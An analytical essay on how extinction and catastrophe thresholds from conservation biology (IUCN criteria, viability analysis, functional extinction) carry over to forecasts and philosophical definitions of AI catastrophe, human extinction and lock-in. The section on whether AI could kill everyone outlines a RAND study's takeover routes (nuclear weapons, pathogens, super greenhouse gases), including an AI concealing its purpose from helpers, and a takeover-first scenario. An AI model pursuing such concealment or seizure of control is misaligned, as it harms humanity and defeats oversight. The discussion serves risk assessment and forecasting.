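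Biologists use population viability analysis, a family of methods that project a population into the future, to estimate whether it can sustain itself. A typical model starts with the current number of animals and their average rates of survival and breeding. For each simulated year, the computer varies those rates at random to represent good and bad years. It also randomly selects which individuals die and the sex of each newborn, and it may add an occasional fire or epidemic. The share of simulations in which the population dies out by a given date is the estimated probability of extinction. IUCN suggests running between 1,000 and 10,000 simulations.

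These models are least reliable when numbers are very low. A simulated population might fall to three animals and recover, but three real animals could all be male or never find one another. Animals of many species also breed or survive less well when few others are around, which biologists call an Allee effect. If a model leaves out such problems for lack of data, IUCN allows assessors to count a population as extinct when it falls to some number above zero, called a quasi-extinction threshold. For example, assessors who model only the females should treat one remaining female as extinction.

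A quasi-extinction threshold can therefore mark the point at which the modeller stops trusting the model, without implying that every population below it will go extinct.

The choice of threshold can change the answer enormously. Take a population of N animals with no long-term trend, whose size goes up or down at random each year. If the yearly changes in the logarithm of its size are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ, the chance that it falls to a threshold Q within T years is approximately

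2 × Φ(−ln(N/Q) / (σ√T))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. With 500 animals, a typical yearly change of about 20% (σ = 0.2) and a period of 100 years, the results are:

| Quasi-extinction threshold | Chance of reaching it within 100 years |
|---|---|
| 1 animal | 0.2% |
| 20 animals | 11% |
| 50 animals | 25% |

Every row describes the same population. The formula is much simpler than a full viability analysis and ignores crowding, but the problem it illustrates is general. Two forecasters could agree completely about a population and still give "extinction" probabilities that differ by a factor of 100.

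### Criterion E

The Red List uses these probabilities in criterion E, one of five criteria under which a species can qualify as threatened.

| Category | Minimum probability of extinction in the wild | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Critically Endangered | 50% | 10 years or three generations, whichever is longer, up to 100 years |
| Endangered | 20% | 20 years or five generations, whichever is longer, up to 100 years |
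| Vulnerable | 10% | 100 years |

In the example above, assessors using a threshold of 20 animals would list the population as Vulnerable, while those using a threshold of one would not list it under criterion E.

IUCN requires a numerical analysis, so a phrase like "high probability of extinction" is not enough, but the number can be rough. Assessors can build an optimistic and a pessimistic version of a model, and if even the optimistic one gives a 10% chance of extinction within 100 years, the species is at least Vulnerable. When a species lives in one small area, they can also skip the population model and estimate the chance that something destroys its whole habitat. IUCN treats that estimate as a lower bound on the extinction risk, because the species could die out in other ways. Any estimate of human extinction risk that covers only one cause is also a lower bound.

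Few species qualify under criterion E. It needs more data than the other criteria, which rely on signs such as a shrinking range or a falling population.

IUCN's guidelines exclude humans, but its scale helps put estimates of AI risk in perspective. Evan Hubinger estimates a chance above 10% that AI kills all humans within a decade, which would be enough to classify humans as Vulnerable if it came from an acceptable analysis. Critically Endangered would require a 50% chance of extinction within three generations, or roughly 75 to 90 years for humans, and conservationists routinely act on probabilities well below 50%.

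### Minimum viable populations

Biologists can also use the same calculation to work back from an acceptable risk of extinction over a chosen period to the number of animals needed, which is called the minimum viable population.

With the formula above and a quasi-extinction threshold of 20, a population whose size typically changes by 20% a year needs about 1,000 animals for a 95% chance of staying above the threshold for a century, and about 3,500 for a 99% chance. If its size typically changes by 30% a year, it needs about 7,200 for even a 95% chance. A species therefore has no minimum viable population until somebody chooses the risk and the period, and neither choice is a biological fact. In an influential 1981 definition, Mark Shaffer tentatively proposed a 99% chance of survival for 1,000 years.

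Conservationists often have too little data for such calculations and fall back on rules of thumb. The best known is Ian Franklin's genetic 50/500 rule from 1980. A population loses a fraction 1/(2Nₑ) of its genetic variation each generation. Nₑ is the effective population size, which is the size of an idealised population that would lose variation at the same rate. At an effective size of 50, the loss is 1% per generation, or about 10% over ten generations. Franklin considered that tolerable for a short time, and proposed an effective size of 500 to preserve enough variation for a species to keep adapting.

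People often misread these figures as headcounts. Effective size is usually much smaller than the number of animals, because some animals never breed and others have many young. An effective size of 500 may therefore require several thousand adults.

Biologists also disagree about the numbers. Richard Frankham and colleagues argued in 2014 for doubling them to 100 and 1,000, while others defended the original rule. Another group had proposed a target of about 5,000 adults for all kinds of species, but Curtis Flather and colleagues replied in 2011 that estimates vary too much, both between and within species, to support any universal number. Flather and colleagues seem to be right, given how much the answer changes in even the simple example above. A rule of thumb can still help decide which populations to worry about first, but it is weak evidence that a particular population will survive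 or die out.

### Measuring a species' role

No single scale works for ecological function, because species do such different things. Akçakaya, Rodrigues and colleagues addressed this problem for the Green List, an IUCN scheme for measuring how far a species has recovered. They define a species' function as all of its interactions, including its influence on the ecosystem and its characteristic social behaviour, such as migration or forming colonies. Functionality is the extent to which a population performs that function in a particular place and time. They assess failure to reproduce separately, as a problem of viability, which avoids the confusion in the koala story.

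One of their two methods is confirmation, which works forward from what the species does. For sea otters off California, it would go roughly like this:

1. List the otters' interactions with other species. Otters eat sea urchins.
2. Identify the ecological process involved. By eating urchins, otters stop them from destroying the kelp.
3. Choose something to measure, such as whether kelp forests persist.
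4. Find out how it changes with the number of otters. One study put the threshold at 6.3 otters per kilometre surveyed, below which the kelp forests are not maintained.

In the other method, elimination, assessors look for symptoms of lost function. They check whether a fall in the population has reduced another native species, let some species become overabundant or changed the animals' behaviour. They can compare places or periods in which the species was more and less common. If they rule out all these symptoms, they infer that the population is functional. If nobody can identify a function, they can use the population's density before people disturbed it as a stand-in.

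The otter threshold is convenient because kelp responds abruptly to otter numbers. When function fades gradually, Akçakaya and colleagues accept that assessors have to pick a cut-off, such as 50%, based on how much recovery they aim for. The relationship can also show hysteresis, meaning that a population may have to grow well above the level at which it lost its role before it regains that role. Sometimes a population is too large to be functional. Where sharks have disappeared, for example, turtles can multiply and overgraze the seagrass.

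Akçakaya and colleagues wanted a higher target than survival, so a population that falls short of it is not necessarily in danger. "Not fully functional" can describe a mild shortage of otters or their complete absence.

### When another species disappears first

In a 2013 study, the ecologist Torbjörn Säterberg and colleagues defined functional extinction by a species' effect on other species rather than by a percentage. They used mathematical models of food webs, some based on real ecosystems and others artificial, in which each species' abundance depends on its links to the others. They raised one species' death rate until some species in the web went extinct. If a different species went extinct first, they classed the one whose death rate they had raised as functionally extinct, because it was still present but no longer abundant enough to keep the other alive.

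The first extinction was often of another species, in up to 80% of cases, so a species can lose its ecological role well before its own survival is in danger. *Functional Extinctions of Species in Ecological Networks*, Säterberg's doctoral thesis, adds that the species lost was often not directly linked to the one whose death rate had risen. For instance, a predator might keep a strong competitor's numbers down, and when the predator becomes scarce, the competitor crowds out a third species that the predator does not eat.

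Large predators at the top of food chains could withstand only small declines before another species went extinct. American Forests' *Here but functionally gone* gives a figure of as little as 30%. A 30% fall over ten years or three generations is also the smallest decline for which the Red List normally lists a species as threatened. In these models, a predator's decline could therefore already have caused another species' extinction by the time the predator first counted as Vulnerable.

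The results come from models, though ecologists have observed the same kind of effect with sea otters. The definition is also strict in that it applies only once a species has completely vanished from the web. Guanacos in north-western Patagonia lost their role as prey, but the pumas survived because they had hares to eat, so a test based only on extinctions would miss that loss.

Later in the thesis, Säterberg replaced extinction with a higher threshold, the biomass below which a fish stock is at high risk of failing to replenish itself. In a model of the main Baltic Sea stocks, fishing the most abundant one more heavily made it more likely that all of them would stay above their thresholds. So a decline in one species can benefit the others, and whether it counts as damage depends on which species the assessor wants to protect.

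### How far the comparison with humans goes

Conservation biologists designed these measures for other species, so applying them to humans is only an analogy. "AI catastrophe" combines two outcomes, much as "functionally extinct" did for koalas. The viability sense corresponds to a human population too small or too scattered to recover. The ecological sense corresponds more loosely to a future in which people survive, perhaps in their billions, but have no control over events.

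The viability half of the analogy works fairly well. Several forecasting studies use a cut-off of 5,000 people for human extinction, which acts as a quasi-extinction threshold. It allows a question to resolve before the last death, and it need not imply that 4,999 people would be doomed. But like other headcounts, it ignores the survivors' age, health and location. Ten thousand survivors all over 60 would have almost no chance of recovering, while 4,000 healthy young adults in one fertile valley might do well. If the same 4,000 were spread over 400 islands with no boats, most groups would probably die out.

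Unlike other animals, people could also organise their own recovery. The northern white rhinos' best hope is a project in which scientists combine eggs from Fatu with frozen sperm and implant the embryos in southern white rhinos. Human survivors could gather in one place, record who was related to whom and plan their families to limit inbreeding, so they might recover from a smaller number than a comparable wild mammal could.

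But this depends on what caused the collapse. Viability models assume that bad years happen at random, so they don't account for an AI deliberately hunting the survivors. In that case, neither 5,000 nor 500,000 people would be a safe number.

The ecological half of the analogy is weaker. An ecologist judges a guanaco's function by its effect on pumas and grassland. If hares feed the pumas just as well, the pumas are fine, and the guanaco loses nothing by no longer being their prey and is arguably better off. But people care about control over their own lives for its own sake, as well as for what they can do with it. If an AI government ran everything as competently as people had, the roads and hospitals would be fine, but people would still have lost the power to decide. A definition based only on whether the work gets done would not count that loss.

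A possible substitute is to adapt IUCN's ten-year test for whether animals that depend on people still count as wild, and ask whether humanity would die out within ten years if AI systems stopped supplying food and medicine. This test has a clear threshold and a time limit, but it measures dependence instead of control. People might still control machines they relied on entirely, and an AI might rule self-sufficient farmers without giving them any say.

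Ecological functional extinction can also be temporary. Zanón Martínez and colleagues suggest that native prey in Santa Cruz may have recovered after many sheep farmers abandoned their ranches between 1991 and 2003, and they think native prey could be restored in the north-west too. Humans might likewise lose control for five years and then regain it, which would be frightening but would not ruin humanity's long-term prospects. Control could be harder to regain than to keep, because an AI in power could resist. Recovery is similarly harder for the populations that must climb well past their old threshold. A forecasting question about permanent loss of control therefore has to specify how long the loss must last, or what evidence would show that people could not reverse it.

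## Population thresholds for human catastrophe and extinction

It is easier to count deaths than to measure control, so most forecasting studies define an AI catastrophe by how many people die or how many survive. Many use the same two thresholds. They define a global catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, which today would mean about 800 million deaths, and human extinction as a population below 5,000.

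### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute used both thresholds in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to a post that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI and nuclear weapons took part. Over four stages, they made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them. The institute rewarded accuracy and good written arguments.

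| Event by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% (AI experts) |
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts) |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* adds that the two groups were furthest apart on AI, measured in percentage points, and closest on nuclear war. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

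Recruitment may explain part of the gap. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement work on extinction risks. A different set of experts might have given quite different medians, though this doesn't mean these experts were wrong.

The choice of threshold also changed which danger looked worse. Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, nearly twice their figure for AI. They gave nuclear weapons a 0.074% chance of causing extinction, about a fifth of their figure for AI. A government using these forecasts would have prioritized nuclear weapons if it wanted to prevent mass death, but AI if it cared only about extinction.

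I would not rely much on the decimals, though. The institute also surveyed the public, whose median estimate of extinction risk was 5% in one version of the question and 1 in 15 million in another. The second version asked for odds instead of percentages and gave different examples of unlikely events. An institute employee thought such differences affected the tournament much less, because experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but nobody had tested it on either group.

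### Why 5,000?

The 5,000 figure looks like a convention rather than the result of a calculation. Some biologists have proposed the same number of adults as a minimum viable population for all kinds of species, but two round numbers can easily match by chance. RAND Corporation scientist Michael Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, so 5,000 is unlikely to be a point of no return.

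The exact cut-off probably matters less for humans than for the population of 500 animals in the earlier example. To bring 8 billion people below 5,000, a catastrophe must kill about 99.99994% of them, leaving one survivor in 1.6 million. With a cut-off of 50,000, it must kill about 99.9994%. Few forecasters could explain why a catastrophe would meet one cut-off but not the other. Either way, it has to reach almost everywhere. In the tournament's debate about nuclear war, one forecaster pointed out that Antarctica alone has about 5,000 people in summer.

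The gap between a 10% death toll and 5,000 survivors matters far more. A disaster that kills 11% of humanity and one that kills 99.99% both count as catastrophes but not as extinction.

### Ordinary deaths and births

A little over 60 million people die in a normal year, or roughly 4% of humanity every five years. Whether these deaths count towards the 10% threshold depends on its wording.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 expert survey counted any five-year period as a catastrophe if more than 10% of those living when it began were dead by its end. Taken literally, this includes people who die of old age, so a disaster would need to kill only about 6% of humanity, or 500 million people, with ordinary deaths among everyone else making up the rest. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) instead describes a catastrophe as an event that *kills* at least 10%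 of the population, which means the disaster itself has to kill 800 million people. The institute treats the two as versions of a similar question, but their thresholds differ by about 300 million deaths caused by the disaster.

The literal reading also gives odd results for other periods. Around 1900, roughly 3% of the world's people died each year, so ordinary deaths over five years would have come close to 10% of the population or passed it, even excluding babies born after the five years began. Much of human history would therefore count as a catastrophe. It would be better to count only deaths above the number expected without the disaster, though someone would then have to estimate that number.

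Other questions use the size of the population instead of the number of deaths, so births make a large difference. About 130 million babies are born each year, which adds up to about 8% of the population over five years. If 10% of people died in that time but births continued as normal, the population would shrink by only about 2%. For it to shrink by 10%, about 18% of people would have to die. Births would probably fall during a disaster on this scale, so the share who would have to die would be somewhere between 10% and 18%.

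A population can also shrink without disaster or early deaths. If women everywhere had one child on average for several generations, each generation would be about half the size of the one before, and the population would eventually fall by roughly 11% every five years. A decline that fast is unlikely before 2100, but it would count as a catastrophe in a question based only on net population.

### From catastrophe to extinction

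If a population shrinks by more than 10% in five years, more than 10% of the people alive at the start must have died, since births can only add to the total. The reverse is not true, as the example with normal births shows. Forecasters should therefore never give a net fall of 10% a higher probability than the death of 10% from all causes.

Extinction by 2100 requires an even larger loss. Suppose the population fell from 8 billion by just under 10% every five years, so that no period counted as a catastrophe. The number of periods needed to reach 5,000 is

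ln(8,000,000,000 / 5,000) / −ln(0.9) ≈ 136

which is nearly 680 years. By 2100 there would still be about 1.7 billion people. Anyone who forecasts a fall below 5,000 by 2100 is therefore also forecasting at least one five-year period in which the population drops by more than 10%, and so a catastrophe. A person who rates extinction by that date as likelier than catastrophe has made a mistake.

The 10% threshold for a catastrophe is a share of the people alive when the period begins. If a nuclear war killed 99% of humanity and an AI then caused extinction by killing the last 80 million people, those later deaths would still count as a catastrophe.

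The calculation also shows a gap in the catastrophe definition. A slow decline from 8 billion people to 1.7 billion would be by far the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, but a question about net falls of 10% in five years would resolve as "no".

Since extinction implies catastrophe, it seems natural to divide one probability by the other to find the chance of extinction *given* a catastrophe. For AI, the tournament's medians give about 18% for superforecasters and 25% for AI experts. The division is valid for one person's forecasts, but only a rough guide for medians, because the median forecaster on one question may not be the median forecaster on the other. Here are three invented forecasters:

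| Forecaster | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction given catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1% | 0.9% | 90% |
| Ben | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Chloe | 20% | 16% | 80% |
| **Median** | **10%** | **1%** | **80%** |

Dividing the medians gives 10%, but two of the three people think a catastrophe would probably kill nearly everyone. It is safer to divide each person's numbers first and then take the median.

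In the tournament, AI experts gave catastrophe almost six times the probability that superforecasters did, but the two groups' implied chances of extinction given a catastrophe were fairly close. If these rough ratios are anywhere near right, the groups seem to have disagreed mainly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe, and much less about whether one would lead to extinction.

### Expert forecasts in 2026

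The institute's current figures come from Wave 9 of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the survey it ran in May and June 2026. It asked experts for the probability of an AI catastrophe under two scenarios for progress up to 2030. In the slow one, AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The median forecasts were:

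| Assumption about AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| None specified | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk from the slow to the rapid scenario, which fits the figures for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. For somebody already confident that progress will be rapid, the relevant figures are in the bottom row, because 5% for the century is not the panel's estimate for that scenario.

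The institute recruited this group separately from the AI experts who gave 12% in 2022, so the difference between that figure and the 5% may only reflect who took part, not a decline in experts' concern.

Wave 9 also asked about catastrophes from any cause. With rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of one by 2100, against 10% for an AI catastrophe. Here the institute did calculate AI's share of the total risk for each respondent before taking the median, which was about 67%, the same as dividing the two medians gives. With slow progress, AI's share was roughly 30%.

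In September 2026 the institute also began publishing forecasts from AI models. It reports the median of four leading models, which on 10 September was a 0.47% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The individual forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The models' forecasts were higher than the experts'. The wording of the models' question cannot explain the gap, because it counts only people whom the catastrophe kills, which on its own should have lowered their forecasts.

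The announcement also shows how easily thresholds get mixed up. The Forecasting Research Institute contrasts the experts' figures with Dario Amodei's 25%, which it describes as the chance of human extinction within the next few decades. Axios had reported that number as the chance of things going "really, really badly". Even if Amodei meant extinction, the figures would not be directly comparable, because the experts were estimating the chance that 10% of humanity would die.

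### Smaller disasters

Another Wave 9 question used a much lower threshold, asking whether an AI-driven event would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or AI-introduced errors in critical infrastructure.

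Experts and superforecasters also gave a 25% chance that the event would happen by 2031, assuming it happens at all. The median expert put the chance of it ever happening at 62%, which makes the overall chance of it happening by 2031 about 16%. Quoting the 25% without its condition therefore considerably overstates how likely experts think an early disaster is.

A survey of 272 experts used a threshold between these extremes. It defined a catastrophic outcome as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the global collapse of democracy and civil rights (University of Queensland, 2026). MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that, on current trends, the experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing such an outcome within five years. If people adopted practical safeguards, the experts gave five types that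 high a chance.

These figures and Wave 9's 0.3% by 2030 are based on different death thresholds, so the large gap between them doesn't necessarily mean that forecasters disagree. The survey's threshold of a million deaths is one eight-hundredth of the number needed for a global catastrophe. COVID-19 killed several million people, so it would easily pass the survey's threshold but fall far short of 10% of the population.

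The financial alternatives make comparison harder still. The institute's dashboard of AI forecasts also combines deaths and money, for example by treating 100,000 deaths and $220 billion in damage as equally severe. Dividing the money by the deaths gives each study's implied rate of exchange:

| Source | Threshold | Damage per death |
|---|---|---|
| Wave 9 harm question | 50 deaths or $100 billion | $2 billion |
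| AI forecasting dashboard | 100,000 deaths or $220 billion | $2.2 million |
| University of Queensland survey | 1 million deaths or $100 billion | $100,000 |

Only the dashboard presents the two amounts as equivalent. The others join them with "or", but the amounts chosen still affect what people are forecasting. One airliner crash could satisfy the Wave 9 question, while $100 billion in damage would take an exceptional disaster, so deaths probably account for most of that question's probability. In the Queensland survey, the financial threshold looks much easier to reach than the million deaths. Americans alone reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. At that rate, their losses would pass $100 billion in five years, so it matters a great deal whether separate losses can be added together or must come from a single event.

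### What Metaculus forecasters expect

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has questions about population losses ranging from 10% to extinction. Tamay's *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018) covers a net fall within five years. lbiii's *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (2024) uses the tournament's extinction threshold, and jzima's *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017) covers extinction itself. The forecasts below date from October 2025 to June 2026.

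| Question | Forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Population falls by at least 10% within five years, by 2100 | 35% | 413 |
| If a global catastrophe occurs, AI is the cause | 27% | 433 |
| If an AI catastrophe occurs, it reduces the population by at least 95% | 30% | 304 |
| AI reduces humanity below 5,000 before 2100 | 2% | 76 |
| If the population falls below 400 million by 2100, extinction follows within 20 years | 22% | 44 |
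| Humans go extinct before 2100 | 1% | about 1,700 |

The 35% is surprisingly high. A net fall in population is a stricter condition than the death of 10% of people from all causes, so it should be less likely, but Wave 9's experts gave the deaths only a 10% chance by 2100. The definitions cannot explain that difference, so Metaculus users must expect far more disasters, expect far fewer births, or have thought less carefully about a question that nobody will resolve for 75 years.

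Multiplying the first three rows gives about a 2.8% chance that AI reduces humanity by 95%, to roughly 400 million people. The 2% in the next row would then mean that about 70% of those collapses continue until fewer than 5,000 people remain. Yet forecasters give only a 22% chance that extinction follows within 20 years of a fall below 400 million. The figures don't strictly contradict each other, because an AI might be more thorough than other causes of collapse, and a population below 5,000 isn't necessarily extinct. But they come from different and sometimes tiny groups, and I doubt many respondents checked their answers against the other questions.

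The chained estimate is also unstable. The question about a 95% fall belongs to Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series*, where the forecast was 68% around October 2024. By that December, Metaculus showed 45%, with a range from 13% to 86%, and the forecast has since dropped to 30%. Multiplying the October 2024 values gives 7.5% instead of 2.8%. Over the same period, the forecast for a 10% fall from any cause rose from 30% to 35%.

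### Could AI kill everyone?

Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to establish whether AI could cause extinction at all. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They counted only the death of every human being, a stricter test than 5,000 survivors. They did not ask whether an AI would want to do it. They then examined three possible methods:

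- **Nuclear weapons.** Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, the team thought some people would most likely survive. There are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.
- **Disease.** A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, 160 times the tournament's threshold. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably come close to 100%, but the AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
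- **Climate.** Ordinary global warming would not be enough, since people could move towards the poles. A few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, if an AI managed to have them produced without anyone stopping it.

The hypothesis therefore failed for two of the three methods, although Vermeer stresses how difficult both would be. The team concluded that an AI would fail unless it adopted extinction as a goal, gained control of the necessary physical systems, got people to help while hiding its purpose, and kept operating after society collapsed. Scientific American quotes no probability for any of the scenarios, and the study could not have produced one without estimating how likely such an AI is.

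Critics reply that a more intelligent adversary would choose its own methods, not the team's, and would plan for survivors from the start. It also would not need to begin by killing billions. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01% of the Dutch population. An AI that had won control in a similar way could take as long as it liked to kill everyone else, so isolated communities would be much less of an obstacle.

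This objection is a good reason not to treat the study as reassurance. It is weaker as a criticism of the analysis, because the team's four requirements already include an AI that can keep operating without people and kill those who remain after a collapse. Vermeer and the critics mostly disagree about how likely anyone is to build such a system, and neither side has settled that question.

The objection does expose a problem with deadlines. If an AI took control in 2060 with few deaths and killed the last humans in 2150, every question about extinction by 2100 would resolve as "no", and so might every question about a 10% catastrophe. Some tournament forecasters also argued that AI would have little reason to go to the effort of killing millions of people in remote places. Anyone who accepts this argument has a reason to rate takeover as much more likely than extinction.

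## Extinction-only definitions against definitions that include lock-in

If an AI took control of the world and left everyone alive, a forecasting question about human extinction would resolve as "no". Many philosophers would still call this an existential catastrophe, because their definitions also include lock-in. Lock-in is a state of affairs so stable that later generations cannot change it, such as a permanent dictatorship or a permanent loss of human control.

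### Bostrom and Ord on lost potential

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the field its standard definition. In 2002 Bostrom described an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth, or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A 2013 version adds that the extinction must be premature and that the potential is for "desirable future development". Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, summarise the four kinds of catastrophe that Bostrom listed in 2013:

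- humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity, roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature;
- humanity never reaches maturity, because it collapses for good, keeps collapsing or stops advancing;
- humanity reaches maturity in an irredeemably flawed form;
- humanity reaches maturity but is ruined before it can fulfil its potential.

A permanent AI dictatorship could be a flawed form of maturity. So could a comfortable future that falls far short of what was possible.

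Toby Ord, another philosopher, offered a shorter version in 2020: "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord doesn't mention extinction separately because an extinct humanity has no potential left. The wording is easy to misread, though. Ord estimated a one in six chance of existential catastrophe, and Cremer and Kemp complain that the media repeatedly reported this figure as the chance of extinction.

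### Problems with "the extinction of the human species"

*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) surveys four ways to define the term, based on extinction, lost value, lost expected value and lost potential. The simplest defines it as human extinction, and Greaves finds several problems with this definition.

The definition needs the word "premature" because humanity will die out eventually, if only when the universe can no longer support life. Extinction that came as late as physics allowed would not be a catastrophe in any sense that could guide a decision.

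Defining extinction by species is also a problem, because our descendants might evolve into a new species, which would make *Homo sapiens* extinct without anyone dying early. Greaves argues that replacement by enhanced humans or by AIs need not be a catastrophe either, provided the successors are intelligent and sentient (able to have experiences that feel good or bad). Survivors should count even if they live on other planets, but unrelated aliens should not. With these changes, the definition becomes "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

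The repairs make the definition much harder to apply. A resolver could check whether any members of *Homo sapiens* were alive. But if AIs killed everyone and built their own civilisation, the resolver would have to decide whether those AIs were sentient, and there is no agreed test for that.

The philosopher William MacAskill avoids some of this confusion by using two terms. *Human extinction* means that nobody in the human lineage is left, including descendant species and people who have uploaded their minds to computers. *Total extinction* means that no intelligent life originating on Earth is left. If AIs killed all humans and carried on without them, that would be human extinction but not total extinction. MacAskill points out that if "extinction" meant total extinction, most work on stopping AI from killing everybody would, oddly, count as improving the future, not as preventing extinction.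 A forecasting question about AI killing all humans therefore needs the term *human extinction*.

Even the repaired definition covers only some of the outcomes that worry researchers. Greaves mentions a war or pandemic from which civilisation never recovers, climate change that permanently reduces how many people the Earth can support, and a totalitarian regime that controls the whole world forever.

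### Lost value, expected value and potential

A definition that includes lock-in could count an event as an existential catastrophe if it destroys a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Nobody could then be sure whether an existential catastrophe had happened. For example, a worldwide dictatorship might last forever or collapse after 40 years, and only a permanent one would count. The definition can also include harmless acts. Helping someone across the road could affect which people are born and by chance lead to a permanent tyranny a century later. Greaves finds it a little strange, though not obviously wrong, to call the act of helping a catastrophe.

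Using *expected* value, the average over possible futures weighted by their probabilities, avoids the need to wait and see. In one version that Greaves considers, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E[V | C] > α × (E[V] − E[V | X])

Here E[V] is the expected value of the future before the event, E[V | C] is its expected value given the event, and X is the immediate but painless extinction of humanity. The fraction α sets how large the loss must be. Greaves suggests 90% but also considers 50% reasonable.

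We can assume a global dictatorship has a small chance of being overthrown. We also assume that extinction has a value of 0, that the future had an expected value of 100 before the takeover, and that an overthrow would restore it to 100.

| Value of permanent dictatorship | Chance of overthrow | Expected value lost | Counts if α = 50%? | Counts if α = 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1% | 95% | Yes | Yes |
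| 4 | 20% | 77% | Yes | No |
| 60 | 1% | 40% | No | No |

Someone who cares mainly about health and comfort might choose 60 if the regime provided both. Two people could therefore agree on every fact and probability and still disagree about whether a catastrophe had occurred.

The dictatorship example also causes problems for definitions based on potential. If "potential" means the best future that is still possible, a regime with a 1% chance of being overthrown has destroyed none of it. Potential could instead mean how well things would go if humanity followed the best course. Greaves also rejects this definition, since it assumes away permanent tyrannies, which are catastrophes because humanity does not follow the best course. Greaves concludes that "potential", properly understood, amounts to expected value.

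Expected value also depends on what people know. Suppose a dictatorship has secretly used AI to make itself permanent, while everyone outside its inner circle still hopes to overthrow it. When the public finds out, the expected value of the future falls sharply, so the formula above counts the *discovery* as an existential catastrophe. Greaves prefers to ask what an event would cause, holding fixed what has already happened. Discovering the lock-in doesn't cause it, so only the takeover counts. The date of the assessment also matters. If everybody has known about a lock-in for 13 years, their expectations already include it, so an assessor has to use evidence from before it happened.

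Greaves defines an existential catastrophe as one that permanently destroys a large share of humanity's expected value. This carefully describes what worries philosophers, but it would make a bad forecasting question because the resolver would need to know the value of every possible future and its probability given the evidence.

### A family of endpoints

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, propose something more usable. They treat existential catastrophe as a family of three endpoints:

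- **Human extinction.** No living members of *Homo sapiens* remain.
- **Irreversible civilisational collapse.** People may survive, but they have permanently lost the capacity to sustain or rebuild a viable civilisation.
- **Permanent human disempowerment.** Humanity has lost meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation, along with any realistic way to regain it. People may still be numerous and prosperous.

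A forecaster can give each endpoint its own probability. Because the endpoints can overlap, the chance of at least one may be less than the sum. A forecaster who gives them 2%, 3% and 10% must put that chance between 10% and 15%.

Separating the outcomes also makes it harder to treat evidence for one as evidence for another. Evidence that AI could wreck the world's institutions doesn't establish that it could kill everybody, or that the survivors could never rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a failure to recover by a particular date doesn't prove that the loss is permanent, which is a problem for any question with a deadline. They set no numerical threshold for collapse or disempowerment, so a question writer would still have to decide how much influence is "meaningful".

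### The case for counting only extinction

People can agree that extinction would be terrible, and support the same policy to prevent it, without agreeing why it would be terrible. Bostrom emphasises the enormous number of future lives that would be lost. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, whom Cremer and Kemp cite, argues that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent billions of people from being born.

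Not everyone agrees that extinction would be bad. Greaves notes that some philosophers think early human extinction could be good overall because of the harm people do to other species, and that views that strongly prioritize reducing suffering may not treat extinction as bad. But someone who welcomed extinction could still agree on whether it had happened. That is a big advantage in a forecasting question, because the resolver only has to check one observable fact and doesn't have to judge which futures are good.

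The online essay *Levels of Doom* recommends keeping claims about AI killing everyone separate from broader claims about "existential risk", for a more tactical reason. People who fear extinction often argue for the broader claim because it is easier to defend. But many people already feel that they have little power and are doing fine, so listeners may picture disempowerment, decide it sounds tolerable or unavoidable, and stop worrying.

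### The case for including lock-in

A permanent tyranny could be as bad as extinction, and for people who care most about preventing suffering, it could be worse. It may also be more likely, since a takeover doesn't require killing everyone. *Levels of Doom* points out that many arguments for AI killing everyone would still apply if AIs cared about humans just enough to keep them alive. The objection that an AI wouldn't bother to kill everyone therefore applies only to the claim about extinction.

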